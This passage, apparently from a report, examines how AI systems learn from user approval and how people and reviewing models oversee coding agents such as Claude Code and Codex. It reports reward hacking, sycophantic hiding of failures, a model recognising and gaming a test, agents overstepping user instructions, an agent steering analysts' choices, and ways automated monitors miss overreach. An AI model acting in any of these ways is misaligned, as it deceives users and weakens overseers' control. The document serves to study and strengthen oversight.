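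A later paper by Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, points out that a silent trial, in which a hospital runs the model without showing its predictions to doctors, can't reveal this loop because the predictions can't affect anyone's care. The paper also compares two ways to halve the number of false predictions that enter the records. Having people correct half of them at random preserved the model's performance better than using a stricter threshold. Doctors who check the model's predictions therefore protect future versions of it as well as current patients.

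The EU's AI Act addresses such loops in Article 15(4), which covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Providers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain. The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety laws, such as many medical devices.

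The article would not normally cover an update like the one OpenAI withdrew, because general chatbots and coding assistants usually don't count as high-risk. A provider that retrains its model privately and releases each version separately might also argue that the article doesn't apply because the system doesn't "continue to learn" after release.

### Making approval a safer reward

There is still a good case for learning from users. Jackson and colleagues note that developers can simulate a programmer's computer much more accurately than they can simulate the programmer. Users know what they are trying to achieve, and they often have to live with the result. A hired rater who has three minutes to read an answer may miss a problem that a user discovers the next day.

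OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a complaint doesn't always mean the model should have acted differently. Williams and colleagues' simulated users gave bad ratings when the assistant honestly reported that a booking had failed. A developer who reads such complaints would fix the booking tool, but training on the ratings alone teaches the model to hide the failure.

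Wen and colleagues' results show that rewarding outcomes is better where developers can check them, but outcome measures also have weaknesses. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on artificial tasks with tests as the reward, and found that this too could lead to unexpected reward hacking. Faulty code can go unnoticed, and in the intensive-care example the deaths were real outcomes, but the model had helped to cause them. Developers therefore need some results that neither the model nor its users' trust has affected, such as cases where people decided before seeing the model's answer.

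Limiting the weight of approval also helps, but no single limit is safe for every task. In the earlier example of two displays, the limit was about 35% of the reward, but it would have been different with other numbers. An alternative is to use approval only to choose among answers that have already passed an accuracy check. Users' ratings could then shape an assistant's tone or level of detail, which are matters of preference, without rewarding it for false claims.

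Sycophancy tests should resemble the conversations the model learns from. A developer could ask the same question as users who differ in opinion, confidence or dependence, and check whether the facts and advice change when they shouldn't. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, general tests missed the behaviour because it depended on who was asking.

Even a well-designed test can fail if the model recognises it as a test. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, treated a stated conflict between users and a grader as a test and wrote the code that users preferred. Developers therefore also need to monitor models after release, which is how Cursor noticed that Composer was avoiding edits.

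Fast training cycles leave little time to notice problems. OpenAI took about two days to recognise the problem with GPT-4o after completing the model's release. On a five-hour cycle, a company could release nine more versions in that time, each trained on users' responses to the one before. Automated tests can keep up with that pace, but the expert testers who sensed that GPT-4o was slightly off could not. A developer could have such testers examine a version every week or two and, if they find a problem, restore the last version they approved.

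## Approvals and interruptions in coding agents

The best public record of people approving and stopping an AI's actions comes from coding agents, and most of it concerns Anthropic's Claude Code. Claude Code writes code and also runs commands on the user's computer, so a mistake can do harm before anyone reviews the code. For example, a command can delete a database or upload a password and leave no trace in the finished program.

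### Prompts, standing permissions and interruptions

An approval prompt stops the agent before an action and asks the user to allow or refuse it. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code's manual mode prompts the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. A standing permission approves a class of actions in advance, for example when the user clicks "don't ask again". An interruption stops an agent that is already working.

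Approving a prompt is an acceptance, and refusing one or interrupting the agent is an override. With a standing permission, the user accepts actions they haven't yet seen. Such a permission can also be broader than it looks, since a rule that allows any command starting with `python` lets the agent run any program it can write in Python. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode without prompts, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode.

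Even a user who reads every approval prompt may not learn what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt hadn't made clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run `setup.py` looks routine, but code inside that file may cause the damage.

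### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

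Anthropic thinks that users change how they supervise coding agents as they gain experience. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this interpretation, experienced users are better at directing their supervision to where it is needed.

The figures are also consistent with people checking less because nothing bad has happened so far. Many interruptions have little to do with catching errors. Anthropic used Claude to classify 500,000 interruptions, and 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 14%, users already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves.

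The extra interruptions may not make up for the refusals that auto-approval removes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that users approved 93% of prompts, so they refused about 7%. If a turn would normally trigger *n* prompts, and auto-approval covers an extra 20% of turns among experienced users, it removes 0.2 × 0.07 × *n* refusals per turn, while interruptions rise by only 0.04. Users therefore step in less often overall if a turn would trigger more than about three prompts. This is a rough estimate, since Anthropic measured auto-approval by session and an interruption may achieve more than a refusal does.

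The new and experienced users may also be different kinds of people. Anthropic included only users who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted to give the agent more autonomy from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that its default settings steered new users towards approving each action.

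Surveys give some support to both readings. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 69% of software practitioners said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, but 34% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another often approved requests without much thought because of deadlines. Salerno and colleagues conclude that a system shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a sign that the user wants it to approve such actions in future.

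Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found no sign that those who give agents more autonomy compensate with closer review or more safeguards. In 48 of 77 combinations of development activity and type of action, developers who gave agents more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often. This favours the complacency reading, although a survey taken at one time can't show which habit came first.

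The same survey suggests how both readings could be true of one person, who could watch closely whether the agent is building the right thing and still approve its commands with little scrutiny. The most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than requested (51%). Only 34% chose "about to run a risky command". Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code were also nearly as likely as others to often approve at least one type of action without close review (61% compared with 67%).

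### Approved commands and rejected plans

By August 2026, Anthropic had reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans, which describe what the agent intends to do.

Most commands are routine, so someone who read every prompt might still approve nearly all of them, and rejecting a plan may only mean asking for a different approach. But the contrast shows that users push back on some requests. Plans describe the work in ordinary language and come up occasionally, while permission prompts show technical commands and can come up hundreds of times a day.

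To find out what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Once in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. It also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions. The published totals are enough to fill in all four cells.

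| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89%. Of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, testers caught 6, or 5%. Human approval adds little protection if people miss the same commands as the automated check. Here, requiring both to approve would have raised detection only from 89% to 89.6%.

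Testers' detection rate also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's stayed level. Fatigue is a likely cause, but unless Anthropic randomized when the dangerous command appeared, the testers who had reached 50 prompts may also have been those who clicked through prompts fastest.

The experiment's biggest weakness is that the testers weren't working on their own projects. They had no database to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what, so they may have concentrated on the coding. Developers protecting their own work could do better, but to match auto mode they would have to catch dangerous commands more than six times as often as the testers did.

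People can do much better when prompts are few and easy to read. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the user's instructions. Participants who had to approve every action refused about 60% of these seven. That rate isn't directly comparable with the 13.6% detection rate for clearly dangerous commands, because these actions were unrequested rather than clearly dangerous, but it does show that 13.6% isn't a fixed limit on human attention.

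Yan also tested standing permissions by having one group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they left most decisions until a prompt appeared. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who were asked about every action from the start. The comparison isn't clean, because some of this group joined after random assignment had ended and the group saw only the prompts its own rules produced. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, users approved 133 when prompted and only 15 ran automatically.

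### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

Flagged sessions aren't a random sample, so these percentages don't show how often each mode leads to harm. Suppose the safety systems flag 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto-mode sessions. Then about six manual sessions and seven auto-mode sessions would contain serious harm, even though the percentage is lower for auto mode. To show which mode leads to harm more often, Anthropic would need to report the number of sessions behind its figures.

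Users also chose their own mode, and some save manual approval for their riskiest work. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the software company Gusto describes leaving auto mode when working on live infrastructure to check each action by hand. If many people do this, serious accidents will be more common in manual sessions, however well people review the agent's actions.

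Anthropic was assessing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result, since fewer prompts let the agent do more work. Vorwerck, writing for the company, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. The tester experiment is still good evidence that auto mode beats habitual clicking, because the gap is so large, but it is weak evidence that auto mode beats a developer who carefully reads a few important commands. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but points out that it let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

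### Automated review becomes the default

In the version of auto mode that Anthropic described in March, the agent could read files, and edit them inside the project folder, without review. Other actions went through a fast check, and a slower check re-examined any that the first one flagged. The reviewing model received the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations couldn't influence its decision.

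That version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had identified the danger but treated something the user said as permission. For example, "Clean up the PR" is a request to tidy a proposed code change, not permission to overwrite the project's history. In other cases, the user had approved one similar action earlier. An automated reviewer can therefore infer too much from an approval, as can a system that estimates trust.

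False alarms are less of a problem for automated review than for human review. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, these error rates mean that 10,000 actions would produce about eight correct blocks and 40 false ones. People who saw five false alarms for every real one would soon learn to dismiss the alarms. Fatigue doesn't affect the reviewing model, and after a false block the agent usually finds another way to do the task.

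On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that from 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had set another mode. Enterprise customers got more time to review the change. Claude Code returns to manual prompts after auto mode blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and auto mode ignores standing permissions broad enough to let the agent run any code. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

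On 22 October, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same three plans. The evidence for this step is weaker, because the August figures cover only Claude Code. As Anthropic noted in February, software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and compare it before release. People can't test an email to a client, or reliably take it back. One customer in Vorwerck, a manager at the healthcare company Garner Health, had already set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

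### How OpenAI's Codex limits agents

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also has several approval settings, but it relies partly on a sandbox, in which the operating system limits the files and network connections the agent can reach. The agent can work freely inside the sandbox but needs further approval to go beyond it. Salerno and colleagues add that Codex separates approving an action once from approving it for a whole session or longer, and that OpenAI describes logs of the agent's actions.

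A sandbox doesn't depend on the user's attention or on a model's guess about what the user meant. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that a sandbox works only if someone has configured it correctly. It also allows any change within its limits, including changes the user doesn't want. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed gave an agent access to an entire workspace and asked it to change one project, but the agent changed others as well.

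The two companies' products overlap. Claude Code has an optional sandbox, which Anthropic says cuts permission prompts by 84%, and Codex has a mode with automatic review. A developer can use a sandbox to limit the damage an agent can do and a reviewing model to catch unwanted actions that the sandbox allows.

### What users still reveal without prompts

Without approvals, a provider loses little information. If users approve 97% of ordinary commands and, like the testers, 86% of dangerous ones, an approval multiplies the odds that a command is safe by only 0.97/0.86, or about 1.1. A refusal multiplies the odds that it is dangerous by 0.14/0.03, or about 4.5. These figures are only illustrative because they combine ordinary users with paid testers, but they show that a refusal is much more informative than an approval.

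Anthropic's 52 examples of Claude going too far came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Fewer approval prompts will mean fewer refusals to learn from, and dangerous actions that the reviewing model allows may never enter the test set.

Users can still interrupt an agent, but only while they are watching it. An engineer at the autonomous-driving company Nuro told Vorwerck about running three or four sessions at once, and about an agent that worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. That agent would have had no interruptions however badly it was doing. A low interruption rate, like a low override rate, may mean only that nobody checked.

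Other signals come before or after the work. Users still reject plans, answer the agent's questions, undo changes and decide whether to keep the code. They also show which tasks they consider risky when they switch back to manual approval. These signals are less frequent than approvals, but each takes more thought than clicking "allow".

The agent may influence users' choices even when they think them through. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts study data with a coding agent. For each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. On analytical decisions, the analysts chose that option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked to justify their choices, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

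Neither option was wrong, so this wasn't over-reliance in the usual sense. But a log would record the choices as the analysts' own. If a provider treated accepted plans as evidence of what users prefer, it would partly be measuring what its agent had recommended.

Providers and employers therefore need evidence that doesn't depend on a user stepping in, such as random audits of the actions that auto mode allowed. These audits require records, but only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed logged or audited their agents' actions. Salerno and colleagues found that 58% of their respondents wanted audit logs or other lasting records.

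### The argument that agents wear down their overseers

Anthropic addresses inattentive approval by asking people for approval less often. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem is more fundamental, because using agents weakens the abilities people need to supervise them, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer".

Their argument builds on an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises and knows about the current situation, yet the operator must still take over when something unusual goes wrong. With coding agents, the user must also pursue their own goal while checking a fast stream of commands, plans and explanations. Tired users approve more, and training on their approvals can favour output that sounds confident and is easy to skim, which makes checking even harder.

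The survey by Wu and colleagues supports the claim that supervision is tiring. Half of the developers said agents had reduced their workload but also rated at least five of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding. The evidence for lasting skill loss is more mixed, as the colonoscopy studies showed.

Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to the software and to the workplace:

- Ask a question before a risky approval, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?"
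- Group related actions and show their combined effect, so that the user makes one informed decision.
- Save human attention for actions that need judgement, and use automated checks for the rest.
- Watch for signs of fatigue, such as reviews that get no longer as the work gets more complex.
- Schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly work without AI.
- Give the job of oversight to someone who doesn't benefit from approval, and drop targets that reward speed.

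Auto mode fits the third proposal, so the two approaches are partly compatible. But Mitchell and colleagues would use the time saved to keep people capable of oversight, whereas a company may use it to run more agents at once. Their paper argues for these measures but doesn't test them on coding agents. Wu and colleagues provide some indirect support for showing combined effects. They found that developers who inspected code changes line by line were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review.

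Mitchell and colleagues reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise, often as part of a long plan. They agree that better explanations and logs would help, but argue that these won't be enough, because a tired user may not read them and no display can fix the incentives in a job that rewards quick approval. They also concede that users may dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance.

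### Article 14 and automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Like the Act's rule on feedback loops, Article 14 would seldom apply to a coding agent.

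Knowing about the risks of coding agents may not make developers more careful. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about incidents isn't the same as knowing about one's own bias, and heavier users may hear of more incidents, but the result gives little reason to expect much from brief training on automation bias.

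Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action. Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require this either, because it adds friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic's experiment with testers supports that view. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight as primarily an organisational problem and secondarily an interface design problem. A company could test its own oversight by planting harmless fake commands, as Anthropic did, and counting how many its staff stop at the end of a long day.
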